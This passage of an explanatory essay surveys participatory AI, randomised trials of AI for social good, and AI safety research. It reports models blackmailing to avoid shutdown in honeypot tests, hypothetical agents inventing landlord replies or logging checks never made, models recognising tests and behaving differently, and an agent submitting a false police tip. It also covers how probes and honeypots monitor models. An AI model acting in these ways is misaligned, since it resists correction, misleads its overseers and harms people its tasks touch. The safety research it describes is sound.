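The public had no part in most of the decisions that shaped the model. The researchers wrote 21 example statements to start the voting, moderated the list and set the cut-off so that the two constitutions would contain the same number of ideas. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because a chatbot of the time couldn't report anything, although a model that can send email now could. Participants had no say over the pre-training data, the human feedback that taught the models to be helpful, the prompts used in training, or whether Anthropic should build or release such models. Nobody asked them what the model should do when two principles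 conflict. Anthropic itself later chose to add a principle on disability rights from the exercise to the constitution for Claude 3. Participants therefore collaborated on the principles and were at most informed about everything else.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule. The consensus score partly answers this objection, since a statement needs support in both groups. But the software formed those groups from voting patterns, and a minority may not form a group of its own. If one participant in ten objects to a statement, and the objectors are split evenly between the two groups, the statement still scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and passes easily. The team didn't break the votes down by demographic group, partly to protect privacy, so the study can't show whether this happened.

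### Te Hiku Media's Māori language technology

Te Hiku Media, a radio station and technology developer in Kaitaia, in the far north of New Zealand, belongs collectively to five Māori tribes. It wanted software to transcribe its thousands of hours of recordings of Māori speakers, many of them elders. In 2018 it asked the public to read phrases aloud. More than 2,500 people signed up in ten days and read over 200,000 phrases, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*.

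The station's language specialists check recordings before they enter the training data, and they can also stop a release. In *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies*, Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024) describe a release the specialists stopped. Engineers had built a new version of the speech recogniser to fix a fault that lost text when one speaker took over from another. The new version made fewer errors overall, but it no longer reliably handled the pronunciation of many native speakers in the region, who say the written "wh" as "h". It turned "whakamua" ("forward") into "haka mua", which makes no sense.

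Judged only by its average error rate, the new version of the model was ready for release. The specialists refused to release it because it garbled the local dialect and would fail the people it was for. They accepted another new fault, a confusion between two small grammatical words, because the result was still grammatical. The team suspected that 930 hours of added English recordings had taught the model to write every "h" sound as "h", so it added about 90 hours of speech rich in regional accents and more than 500 hours of artificial recordings that switched between languages. This fixed the dialect problem and lowered the error rate further. Over the life of the project, the share of words the model gets wrong has fallen from 27% to 10%. Te Hiku made these measurements itself, on its own test sentences, but the dialect case is good evidence that the specialists' veto changed the product.

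In *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022), the station Te Hiku Media calls itself the *kaitiaki*, or guardian, rather than owner, of recordings that remain tied to the people who made them and to their ancestors. Its *kaitiakitanga* (guardianship) licence requires any benefit from the data to go back to its source. The station doesn't release the data openly, because companies with more money and computers would gain most from it. Outside developers must sign a binding agreement to use its language tools. *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (Kukutai, 2024) lists some of the uses the agreement rules out, including surveillance and building new collections of Māori text or speech.

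This counts as ownership on the scale, with a veto over both the release of a model and the use of the data. But Kukutai points out that New Zealand has no law on Māori data sovereignty and that its privacy law doesn't recognise collective rights. The agreement binds only those who sign it, so it doesn't stop other companies from copying Māori speech from elsewhere on the internet. Computing power is another weak point. Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) describes a separate Māori voice model whose developer wants three tribes to become its guardians. The model runs on hosting and computing power that a local company has donated for one year.

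Masakhane, a network of more than 400 people working on African languages, chose greater openness. Its members voted on meeting agendas, moved freely between roles and produced translation benchmarks for 39 languages. They had as much control over their process as Te Hiku has over its own. But Birhane and colleagues warn that companies can use such open work in commercial products without giving anything back. A community that shares its data helps other researchers build on its work but gives up most of its power over what they build.

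### How much power participants usually hold

Te Hiku is unusual. Delgado and colleagues examined 80 research papers whose teams reported using participatory methods to design AI, and most of the participation was consultation. Every project let people influence the user interface, for example how the system explains its outputs. Only eight involved them in setting the system's purpose, and only eight let them influence the model itself, such as what it should optimise or where to set a threshold. Project leaders chose most of the participants in 74 of the 80 projects. Of the 68 projects that gathered people's preferences through methods such as interviews and surveys, 57 did so only once.

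None of the 80 projects let participants decide against using AI. This is partly an effect of the sample, since a project whose participants rejected AI would probably not have become a paper about designing an AI system. But interviews with 12 of the researchers also found that they could often discuss with participants how to use AI, but not whether to use it. They blamed deadlines, funding and managers' targets. Twenty years after UTOPIA, Sjögren and Sundblad similarly said that designers neglected their methods more from lack of time and insight than from ill will.

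*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), a newer survey, mapped 131 participatory AI projects. People took part in defining the problem in 85 of them and in governance in 72, and only six were classed as public consultation. Although these figures look more hopeful, they don't show that participants have gained power since 2023, because Mushkani left out projects with no documented way for people to influence decisions. The survey also included public registers and community organisations that a search of research papers would mostly miss. Its entries rely on public documents, found mainly through English and German searches, and Mushkani warns against treating the collection as a census.

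Both reviews found that affected people rarely help to build the model. Mushkani found participation in training in 16 projects (12%) and in model development in nine (7%), close to the one in ten that Delgado and colleagues found. Affected people may help to frame a problem or oversee a finished system, but specialists still do nearly all the work between those stages.

### Objections to participation, and the replies

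Birhane and colleagues quote a French poster from May 1968 that conjugates the verb "participate" but ends with "they profit". AI companies depend on a lot of human work that one could loosely call participation. More than 49,000 workers in 167 countries sorted the pictures for ImageNet through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, and had no say in how the result was used. Birhane and colleagues distinguish labour from participation, and say that a participatory project should give people a fair return and a part in its decisions. Paying people meets only part of this standard, because a well-paid labeller still has no power over the system. A volunteer for Te Hiku, by contrast, can expect some benefit from a tool that serves the language.

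"Participation-washing" is the use of a participatory exercise to make a decision look legitimate when its organisers have already made it. Birhane and colleagues compare it to British colonial rule in Africa in the 1920s, when officials governed through local chiefs to make their own orders look local. Some researchers argue that a little participation is better than none. One of them told Delgado and colleagues that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours". The argument is fair for a two-hour workshop that improves a screen layout, but weak if the organisers then announce that the community designed the system, because people who object later will be told that they have already had their say. Repeated consultation without results also wears people out, which *The Right to AI* (2025) calls participation fatigue.

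Mushkani proposes making such claims checkable by requiring projects to state who took part, at what stage, which decisions they influenced and how their input reached those decisions. Amsterdam's council would have done poorly by this standard, through no fault of its members.

The participants may also be the wrong people. Those with little time, education or connections are the least likely to attend, and they are often the people a system affects most. One researcher admitted to Delgado and colleagues that the team had started with people it could easily contact and left out those it most wanted to benefit. A common remedy is to draw a sample that resembles the whole country, as Huang and colleagues did. This makes it harder for organisers to pick people who agree with them, but it gives a small group few places. Participatory designers often look for the people with most at stake instead.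 Young argues in *Participatory AI Begin with the Most Affected People* that their knowledge helps developers find real problems. Seeking out the most affected people seems better for a welfare algorithm, since most citizens will never encounter it. It is much less obvious whom to seek out for a chatbot that answers questions about everything.

Scale is the hardest problem. A printers' union knew its members and the machines they used, whereas the makers of a general-purpose model can't foresee most of its uses. *Participatory AI* (2025) accepts that large models have changed the conditions for participatory design, so its methods must change too. *The Right to AI* suggests combining common standards with local freedom to adapt them. WeBuildAI's approach scales in one respect, since a person builds a model once and it can then vote for them thousands of times a day, but it needs a narrow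 decision with factors that people can compare. Collective Constitutional AI can cover almost any topic, but in less depth. Participants voted on about 38 statements each, without discussing them or seeing examples of how a model would apply them. Huang and colleagues suggest adding discussion and examples, because people who agree that a chatbot should be unbiased may disagree about what an unbiased answer looks like.

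Chatbots give too many answers for the public to supervise each one, but that doesn't explain why the public has no part in the few large decisions, such as whether to release a model at all. A company could ask 1,000 people that question about as easily as it could ask them whether the model should be friendly, though it would then have to accept that they might say no.

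## Do projects that apply AI to public problems deliver measurable benefits?

Hans de Zwart asked why Amsterdam hadn't built a model to find people who were missing out on welfare. Projects in AI for social good often start with a question like his, and their builders judge them by whether they make people better off. Fairness measurements and audits can't show whether a system does this, because it can pass all of them without helping anyone.

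The best evidence that these projects help comes from randomised trials. Researchers assign people to groups by chance, so a later difference between the groups is probably due to the AI system. The choice of outcome also matters a lot, because it is much easier to get people to listen to health advice than to make them healthier.

### Choosing which mothers to call

ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, sends pregnant women and new mothers a short recorded health message every week until the child is one. About 90% of the women live below the international poverty line, and roughly 22% drop out within three months. ARMMAN's health workers can call women to encourage them to keep listening, but the program serves many thousands of women and the workers have time for only a few hundred calls a week.

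*Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) describes software that decides which women to call. It treats the decision as a *restless multi-armed bandit*, a problem named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler with a few coins must choose which machines in a row to play. The machines are "restless" if they change even when nobody plays them, as a woman's listening habits may change when nobody calls her.

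Each week, every woman is in one of two states. She is *engaging* if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds, and *not engaging* otherwise. There are two possible actions, to call her or not. The program earns one point for each woman who is engaging that week and tries to earn as many points as possible over time, with later weeks counting for slightly less. If there are N women and the staff can make K calls, the budget is

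a₁ + a₂ + … + a_N ≤ K

where a is 1 for a woman who gets a call that week and 0 for everyone else.

Computing the best plan for thousands of women is practically impossible, so the software uses a shortcut that the mathematician Peter Whittle published in 1988. Imagine that the planner earns a bonus of λ points for each week it leaves a particular woman alone. With a tiny bonus it would still call her if a call would help, and with a huge one it wouldn't. Her *Whittle index* is the bonus at which the two actions are equally good:

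W(s) = the smallest λ for which Q(s, no call) = Q(s, call)

Here s is her current state, and Q is the total of points and bonuses the planner can expect from then on. A high index means a call would achieve a lot, so each week the staff call the K women with the highest indices.

A simple case shows what the index rewards. Suppose a call makes no difference to a woman who is already listening. For a woman who has stopped, let r be the chance that she starts again next week without a call and c the chance that she does so with one. Let k be the chance that a listener is still listening a week later, and let each week count for β times as much as the week before. The index for a woman who has stopped is then

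W = β(c − r) / [1 − β(k − r)]

The numerator is how much a call raises the chance that she returns, and the denominator adjusts for how long a return is likely to last. Here are three invented women, with β and k both set to 0.9.

| | Returns without a call (r) | Returns with a call (c) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman A | 10% | 50% | 1.29 |
| Woman B | 10% | 15% | 0.16 |
| Woman C | 60% | 90% | 0.37 |

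A program that only predicted who would drop out would rank A and B equally, even though a call helps B very little. The team first tried such a predictor, then switched to the bandit after working through the problem with ARMMAN.

The software also needs the probabilities for each woman, but few women had ever received a call. Mate and colleagues sorted 4,238 earlier participants into 40 groups with similar listening habits and pooled the data within each group. They then used registration details, such as age, education and income, to place each new woman in a group.

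The trial began in April 2021 with 23,003 women and lasted seven weeks. Listening declined in every group. The researchers added up each week's shortfall from the starting level, which came to 1,944 lost weeks of listening in the group without extra calls.

| Group | Women | Extra calls | Lost weeks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra calls | 7,667 | None | – |
| Called in order of enrolment | 7,668 | About 225 a week | 101 (5%) |
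| Called in order of Whittle index | 7,668 | About 225 a week | 622 (32%) |

The difference between the bandit group and the group without calls had a p-value of 0.044, meaning a difference at least this large would turn up about 4% of the time if the calls had no effect. The difference between the bandit and the plain list had a p-value of 0.098, which is above the usual cut-off of 0.05, though Mate and colleagues count it as significant. The trial is therefore fair evidence that the bandit's calls worked better than no calls, and weaker evidence that they worked better than calls made by going down a list. The gain was also small in absolute terms, at about 0.4 extra weeks of listening per call during the trial.

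ARMMAN used the system, called SAHELI, from April 2022 until summer 2025. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) says it benefited more than 350,000 mothers, but that figure is the number of women it served. The paper also reports a later trial with 9,000 women. A newer version, trained to produce good call lists instead of accurate predictions, prevented 31% of the lost listening. A version that predicted the probabilities first and then ranked the women, as the 2021 system had, prevented only 10%. The result is encouraging for the newer method, but also suggests that the 32% from 2021 was partly luck or depended on the women in that trial.

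### From listening to health

Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025) tested whether the calls changed what mothers knew and did in *Beyond Listenership*. They randomly divided 34,453 women into a group that could receive calls and a group that couldn't, then surveyed some of the women the software had selected in the first group and some it would have selected in the second. They highlight three of the 22 results they report for the women who enrolled in the first two months.

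| Answer | No call | Call | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still taking iron pills after the birth | 23.4% | 28.3% | 0.098 |
| Still taking calcium pills after the birth | 24.4% | 30.6% | 0.041 |
| Baby weighed at least 2.5 kg | 76.6% | 83.6% | 0.008 |

These results are weaker than the paper's conclusion that AI-based interventions led to significantly better health behaviour. About one of the 22 comparisons would be expected to have a p-value below 0.05 by chance, and two did. The paper treats the birth-weight answer as a sign of knowledge, but 99% of mothers in both groups said they knew their baby's weight, and an answer was counted as correct only if the baby was heavy enough. Women who enrolled in the third month showed no significant difference, which the researchers attribute to these women already listening more.

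The comparison was also less random than the original division. The researchers surveyed women in the call group only if they had answered the health worker's call, and women who answer such calls may already look after themselves better. The team matched the two groups by Whittle index, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. Because no group received calls from a list made without SAHELI, any benefit could come from talking to a health worker, regardless of how the women were chosen. The study did not measure illness or death. There is reasonably good evidence that SAHELI kept women listening, but the evidence that it improved their health is still weak.

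### Finding the poor in Togo

When Togo locked down in April 2020, its government began sending about $10 every two weeks by phone to people who could no longer work. It had no register of household incomes, so it first paid people in and around the capital whose voter registration listed an informal job. It then wanted to extend the payments to the rural poor, with help from the non-profit GiveDirectly.

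Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, describe how they helped the government decide who would get aid. They used wealth estimates from satellite pictures to find the 100 poorest of the country's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative areas. They then surveyed a sample of phone subscribers, matched their answers to their phone records, and trained a model to estimate other subscribers' poverty from phone records alone. Because the money would cover 29% of people in the chosen areas, they calculated each method's *exclusion error*, the share of the poorest 29% that it would miss. They did the same for a hypothetical national programme.

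| Method | Rural programme | Imaginary national programme |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records and machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger areas) | 61% | 55% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Poorest occupations | 59% | 48% |
| Informal workers, the original rule | 78% | 76% |
| Lottery | 70% | 71% |
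| Means test based on a full household register | No data | 37% |

Machine learning did best among the methods Togo's government could have used in the countryside, but it missed more than half of the poorest people. For a national programme, paying agricultural workers would have worked slightly better. A full household register would have been better still, at least under ideal conditions, but Togo didn't have one and couldn't build one during the pandemic. Precision also fell by 10% to 14% when the model or phone records were about 18 months old, a loss nearly as large as the method's gain over choosing recipients by area.

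The real programme must have missed more people than the 53% figure reflects, because that figure comes from a survey of phone subscribers, and only half of rural adults owned a phone. Applicants also needed a voter card, which about 13% of adults lacked, according to the electoral commission. Only 35% to 46% of eligible people tried to register, and 28% of those who tried never succeeded. About 27% of registrations didn't match any recent phone records, so the model couldn't score them.

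Aiken and colleagues checked the model for fairness and found that it didn't wrongly exclude women more often than men. But 71% of rural men owned a phone, compared with 33% of rural women. A check that covers only people with phone records can't detect that gap. Selbst and colleagues call this problem the framing trap.

A separate randomised trial tested whether the money helped. It covered 49,083 people in the Savanes region, according to J-PAL's *Mobile Phone Data Compared to Household Surveys*. In *Estimating impact with surveys versus digital traces*, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues found from surveys that the payments improved food security, mental health and people's sense of their own economic position. They didn't find these effects when they tried to estimate them from phone records, although the records were good enough to help decide whom to pay.

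### Language models in clinics and classrooms

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, uses a language model to check clinicians' notes during each visit. Green means no concern, yellow marks advice the clinician may open, and red marks a warning the clinician must read. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a study by Penda and OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Doctors who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of these clinicians' patients said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other clinicians' patients, but the difference was not statistically significant.

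A team led from Kenya and Britain, which included some of Penda's staff, then ran a randomised trial with patients' recovery as its main measure. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), randomly gave the tool to 52 of 103 clinicians and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the rest. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the tool, but not significantly (p = 0.13). Clinicians with the tool wrote better notes, and expert reviewers were more likely to find their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate.

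The tool may still be useful despite this null result. Failures were so rare that plausible effects ranged from 13 fewer per 1,000 patients to one more, and the researchers estimate that detecting modest differences in deaths or hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients. Experts judged about 92% of a sample of red warnings to be safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully acted on only about 20%. The tool used GPT-4o, which is now well behind the best models. A better model would probably give better advice, but clinicians would still have to act on it.

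AI tutoring has run into a similar problem, with pupils making little use of the tutors. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year randomised trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools of Khanmigo, an AI tutor on the Khan Academy website that coaches pupils instead of giving them answers. Mathematics scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. Khan Academy exercises without the tutor have produced similar gains. Nearly all pupils tried Khanmigo, but the typical pupil consulted it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Sal Khan, the site's founder, has emphasised the estimated gain of 0.14 standard deviations for pupils with sustained access. Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) describes a study of an AI reading tutor that most pupils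 wouldn't use.

A trial in Sierra Leone had much better results. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) covers 1,763 pupils in 48 classrooms. In half of the classrooms, teachers were meant to use Google's Gemini model in half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. Scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations (p = 0.029), enough to move an average pupil to about the 60th percentile, and 69% of pupils used the tool. Google was testing its own product, and eight weeks is too short to know whether the gain lasts. Still, building the tutor into a teacher's lessons may well work better than leaving pupils to ask it for help.

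### Rules for people who respond to them

A poverty model has another weakness if a government uses it repeatedly, because people who learn that low phone spending brings in cash have a reason to make fewer calls. *Mechanism design* is the mathematical study of rules for people who know things the organiser doesn't and may act strategically. Assigning school places is a standard example. Suppose each school first admits children who listed it as their first choice. A family that lists a popular school first and doesn't get a place may find its second choice already full, so well-informed families list a safer school first and less informed families lose out. If schools instead make provisional offers, which they can withdraw in favour of a child with higher priority, families lose nothing by listing their real favourite first.

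In 2016 two doctoral students, Rediet Abebe and Kira Goldner, started a reading group on using such methods for social problems. *Mechanism Design for Social Good* (Abebe and Goldner, 2018) sets out the field's aims and discusses health, education and housing, where someone must allocate scarce resources or decide whom to help. The group became EAAMO (Equity and Access in Algorithms, Mechanisms, and Optimization), which has held an annual conference since 2021. EAAMO's *Newsletter #4* (2025) reports more than 3,000 members in 50 countries and describes its mission as putting marginalised groups' interests at the foundation of systems that allocate resources. This mission is close to that of AI ethics research, though EAAMO's members often design the allocation rules themselves.

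### Who decides what is good?

In *Data Science as Political Action*, Ben Green (2022) points out that researchers hold workshops and fellowships on "social good" without a working definition of it, so the label covers projects with very different politics. He argues that researchers rely on unstated assumptions instead, usually that small improvements to existing institutions are the right kind of change. He considers trying to stay out of politics a conservative position because it leaves present arrangements alone.

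Togo's programme supports his point about definitions. The original rule was meant to help workers who had lost their income in the lockdown. When the government decided to target the poorest people instead, the same rule became a bad one, because it was worse than a lottery at finding them. Error rates could not determine which group deserved the money more.

The bandit supports his point about small improvements. The number of calls, K, is fixed before the software runs, so the software can find better uses for health workers' time but can't recommend hiring more of them. Dasgupta and colleagues write that mothers stop taking supplements after birth mainly because health workers give them too little counselling, so hiring more health workers might do more good than a better list of mothers to call.

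Researchers in the field reply that local partners and trials can provide much of what Green finds missing. ARMMAN's staff helped turn a drop-out predictor into a tool for choosing useful calls, discouraged repeated calls to women whose habits hadn't changed, and wrote the health survey. Verma and colleagues say that partners must also help test a system, because mistakes affect people with few resources. Trials can show that a well-meant project isn't working, as with Khanmigo.

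This is a good answer to the charge that engineers impose their own idea of what people need, but it is less convincing as an answer about politics. A partner organisation can't speak for everyone it serves, and Mate and colleagues collected no interviews or feedback from the mothers in the 2021 trial. A trial also provides no evidence about options it didn't include.

Green's argument gave Togo little reason to hold back its payments in 2020, when the alternatives would have missed more of the poorest people. It is a better reason not to let phone records permanently replace a household register, and Aiken and colleagues also say their method should supplement traditional ones. Trials could also test some of the larger choices. For example, ARMMAN could give some districts more health workers and others a better call list, then compare the mothers' health. The SAHELI trials compared ways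 of choosing whom to call, or calls with no calls, but did not test what a larger staff would achieve.

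## How would each tradition study the same system?

A trial like the ones in India and Kenya can show whether an AI system leaves people better off on average. It is a poor way to find out how the system might wrong someone, and researchers who study that question use very different evidence. As a hypothetical example with invented figures, suppose a city uses an *agent*, a language model that can take actions as well as write text, to screen claims for housing benefit.

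The agent handles 40,000 claims a year. It reads each one, compares it with the city's rent register, and emails the landlord if something is unclear. Then it either approves payment or refers the claim to a human investigator, which delays the money by about two months. The city has told it to make each decision within five days.

| Researcher | Question | Data | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
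| Fairness researcher | Does the agent wrongly refer some groups more often? | Decisions, true eligibility, claimants' backgrounds | Compare error rates; change the names on identical claims | Correct the model or its threshold |
| Auditor | Did the city follow its rules, and who answers for mistakes? | Contracts, logs, complaints, appeals | Reconstruct a sample of decisions | A responsible official, appeals, new tests after updates |
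| Participatory designer | What do claimants need, and do they want an agent? | Accounts from claimants and caseworkers | Work through a mock-up together | Redesign the process or drop the agent |
| Safety researcher | Will the agent break rules to meet its target? | Behaviour in invented situations, activity inside the model | Give the agent a chance to cheat | Retrain, restrict or monitor the agent |

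The fairness researcher's main difficulty is finding out who was eligible. Investigators normally see only the referred claims, so she has them check a random sample of all claims. The sample includes 900 eligible claimants born in the country and 900 eligible migrants. The agent had referred 90 of these native-born claimants and 180 of these migrants, so the false positive rates are 10% and 20%. She then resubmits the migrants' claims under local-sounding names. If the rate stays at 20%, the names aren't the cause, and she might check next whether migrants more often have handwritten leases. But she could easily miss a fault that affects everyone equally. If the agent invents a landlord's reply in 2% of claims from every group, her comparison may show no gap.

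The auditor traces 200 decisions from start to finish. She discovers that the supplier replaced the model in March without anyone retesting it, and that investigators usually accept the agent's summary without opening the documents. She recommends giving one official the power to suspend the agent. The weakness of her audit is that it relies on a log the agent writes. A file with the note "landlord confirmed the rent" looks complete even if the agent never emailed the landlord. She could check the outgoing mail, but she might not think to do so.

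The participatory designer talks to claimants, including some who gave up. Many of those who gave up rent a room from another tenant and can't get past the page that asks for a lease in their own name. They never filed a claim, so they appear in neither the fairness researcher's error rates nor the auditor's sample. The city could accept a letter from the main tenant instead, or claimants might tell the city that they would rather deal with a person. Claimants can't see one another's files, so a wrongful referral looks like bad luck to any one of them.

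The safety researcher copies the whole system, takes the rent register offline an hour before a deadline, and watches whether the agent reports the rent as unverified or records a check it never made. She may well discover the invented replies before they harm a real claimant. But she has no particular reason to notice the subtenants, since an agent that turns them away is following the city's instructions. According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers often trace a failure to a badly specified objective (here, the five-day target), while ethics researchers ask whose interests the objective represents.

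The fairness researcher and the safety researcher draw on different literature but run similar experiments. Each alters one detail of an invented case, by changing a claimant's name or switching off the register, and compares the results. They could probably share most of the software.

### Giving an agent the chance to misbehave

Safety researchers call a scene like the register failure a *honeypot*. It gives the agent a goal, a forbidden way to reach that goal and an honest alternative. In the best-known honeypots, from 2025, a model learns that someone is about to shut it down and finds compromising information about that person in the company's email. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) recall in *Teaching Claude Why* that models from across the industry sometimes responded with blackmail.

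A model's output varies from run to run, so researchers repeat each scenario many times and count how often the model misbehaves. They can also change one detail, such as whether the scenario suggests that someone will check the model's work, and compare the two rates.

Suppose the city's agent behaves honestly in all 1,000 runs of the register test. If its true rate of cheating were p, the chance of seeing no cheating would be

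(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰

That chance is about 5% when p is 0.3%, so a higher rate is unlikely. But at 0.3%, the agent would still invent 120 landlord replies if all 40,000 claims offered the same temptation. The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same in tests and in real use. A model that recognises a test may cheat only outside it, and extra test runs would not reveal this. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that such *evaluation awareness* may be more common than the company believes.

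Interpretability offers a partial way round this problem. While a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, h₁, h₂ and so on. Researchers collect these numbers for notes they know to be true and for notes they know to be invented. They then fit a simple detector, called a *probe*:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

The fitting procedure sets the weights (the w's) and the constant b so that invented notes score high and true ones score low. The city could then run the probe every time the agent recorded a landlord's reply. A high score would only suggest that the note was invented, because the probe may have learned something else the invented notes had in common, such as being short.

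Changing a model's internal activations gives better evidence than only reading them. Researchers might find a pattern that appears when the model treats its situation as a test, weaken that pattern, and run the honeypot again. If the agent starts inventing replies, its earlier honesty probably depended on recognising the test. If its behaviour stays the same, they learn less, because they may have weakened the wrong pattern.

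### Teaching a model why

Once researchers find misconduct, the obvious remedy is to train the model on examples of good behaviour. Kutasov and his colleagues at Anthropic tested several ways of doing this, mostly on older Claude models. They thought Claude 4 had blackmailed people in the tests because nearly all its safety training consisted of conversations in which it had no tools. In an unfamiliar scenario with tools, it seemed to fall back on what it had learned in pre-training, including a lot of science fiction about badly behaved machines. One piece of evidence was that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a test of research sabotage when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

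The team measured misconduct as the average over three honeypots, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table gives the amount of training text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in scenes like the tests | About 30 million | 15% |
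| Similar scenes, with the model reasoning about its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More scenes with such reasoning | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The team first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave, in scenes very similar to the tests. Surprisingly, misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. To get better examples, they told the model that wrote them to think about things like honesty and established rules, then removed this instruction before training. The new examples showed the same good conduct but gave reasons for it.

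The advice in the last row came from different scenes, in which a human user has the dilemma and the model only gives advice. The scenes drew on *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of the values and behaviour it intends for its models. A model drafted each piece of advice, then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without the rewriting, the misconduct rate was 19%, barely better than with no extra training. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

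These results support the idea that a model learns more from reasons than from examples of conduct, at least on these tests. They are also strong evidence against training on the test itself, which lowered the honeypot scores but did not reduce misconduct on separate automated checks, so it mostly made the honeypots less informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this kind of training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. For the same reason, the hypothetical city should keep its register test secret from the supplier.

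Kutasov and colleagues state most of the study's limits. Anthropic ran the experiments on its own models, mainly small and medium-sized ones, and the team doesn't fully know why the methods work. They don't expect the methods to stop reward hacking in training that encourages it. A score of zero on three kinds of invented crime doesn't show what a model would do in a situation nobody has thought of.

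### How outsiders judge a safety claim

A fairness auditor in New York at least has a formula to apply, but Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. She adds that when a company reports good results on alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the model to game them.

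Companies therefore present an argument, and outsiders judge whether it is sound. The misalignment part of Anthropic's August report rests on eight claims. For instance, the company claims that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment across all their behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its safeguards would probably stop some kinds of catastrophe. It supports the claim about unnoticed misalignment with its experience of earlier models, how it trained the current ones, and tests of their behaviour.

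METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a review of this argument on 20 October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low as of July. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

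So the reviewers accepted the conclusion but rejected much of the argument for it. The argument matters because limited capability justifies calling a system safe only while it lasts. The hypothetical city might call its agent safe because it can't approve more than one month's rent. If someone raised that limit, the reason would no longer hold, and the city would still know very little about the agent's honesty.

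Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight", and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR drew on extensive private data for its review of another part of the report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Readers can't check much of the reasoning behind METR's work on this subject. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from other AI developers.

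The public can read the audits done under New York's hiring law, but the auditors often lacked the data to do them properly. METR, by contrast, saw a great deal but could publish only part of it.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers no. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can take away METR's authority at any time. The second point seems more serious, because METR's reviewers were willing to criticise the company publicly despite their ties but could not impose consequences, which accountability also requires.

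### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had the model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One of the pages belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police site. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the model filled out a form indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The tip was marked as spam. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the event. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

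A safety researcher would probably start by asking why the model submitted a form about a real murder instead of stopping once the form was filled in. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) takes this approach, classifying the event as submitting a sensitive form when the model should not have. There is no sign that the model was trying to mislead detectives. It had been told to carry out a task, and it seems to have treated a police form like any other. The remedy might be to build imitation websites with sensitive forms, measure how often models submit them, and train the models to stop and ask.

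According to Kutasov and colleagues, Haiku 4.5 is one of only two released models that Anthropic trained on scenes resembling its honeypots. There is no evidence that this training contributed to the tip. But a good honeypot score would have been little help in predicting the tip, because the page contained no bribe, threat or rival goal for the model to resist.

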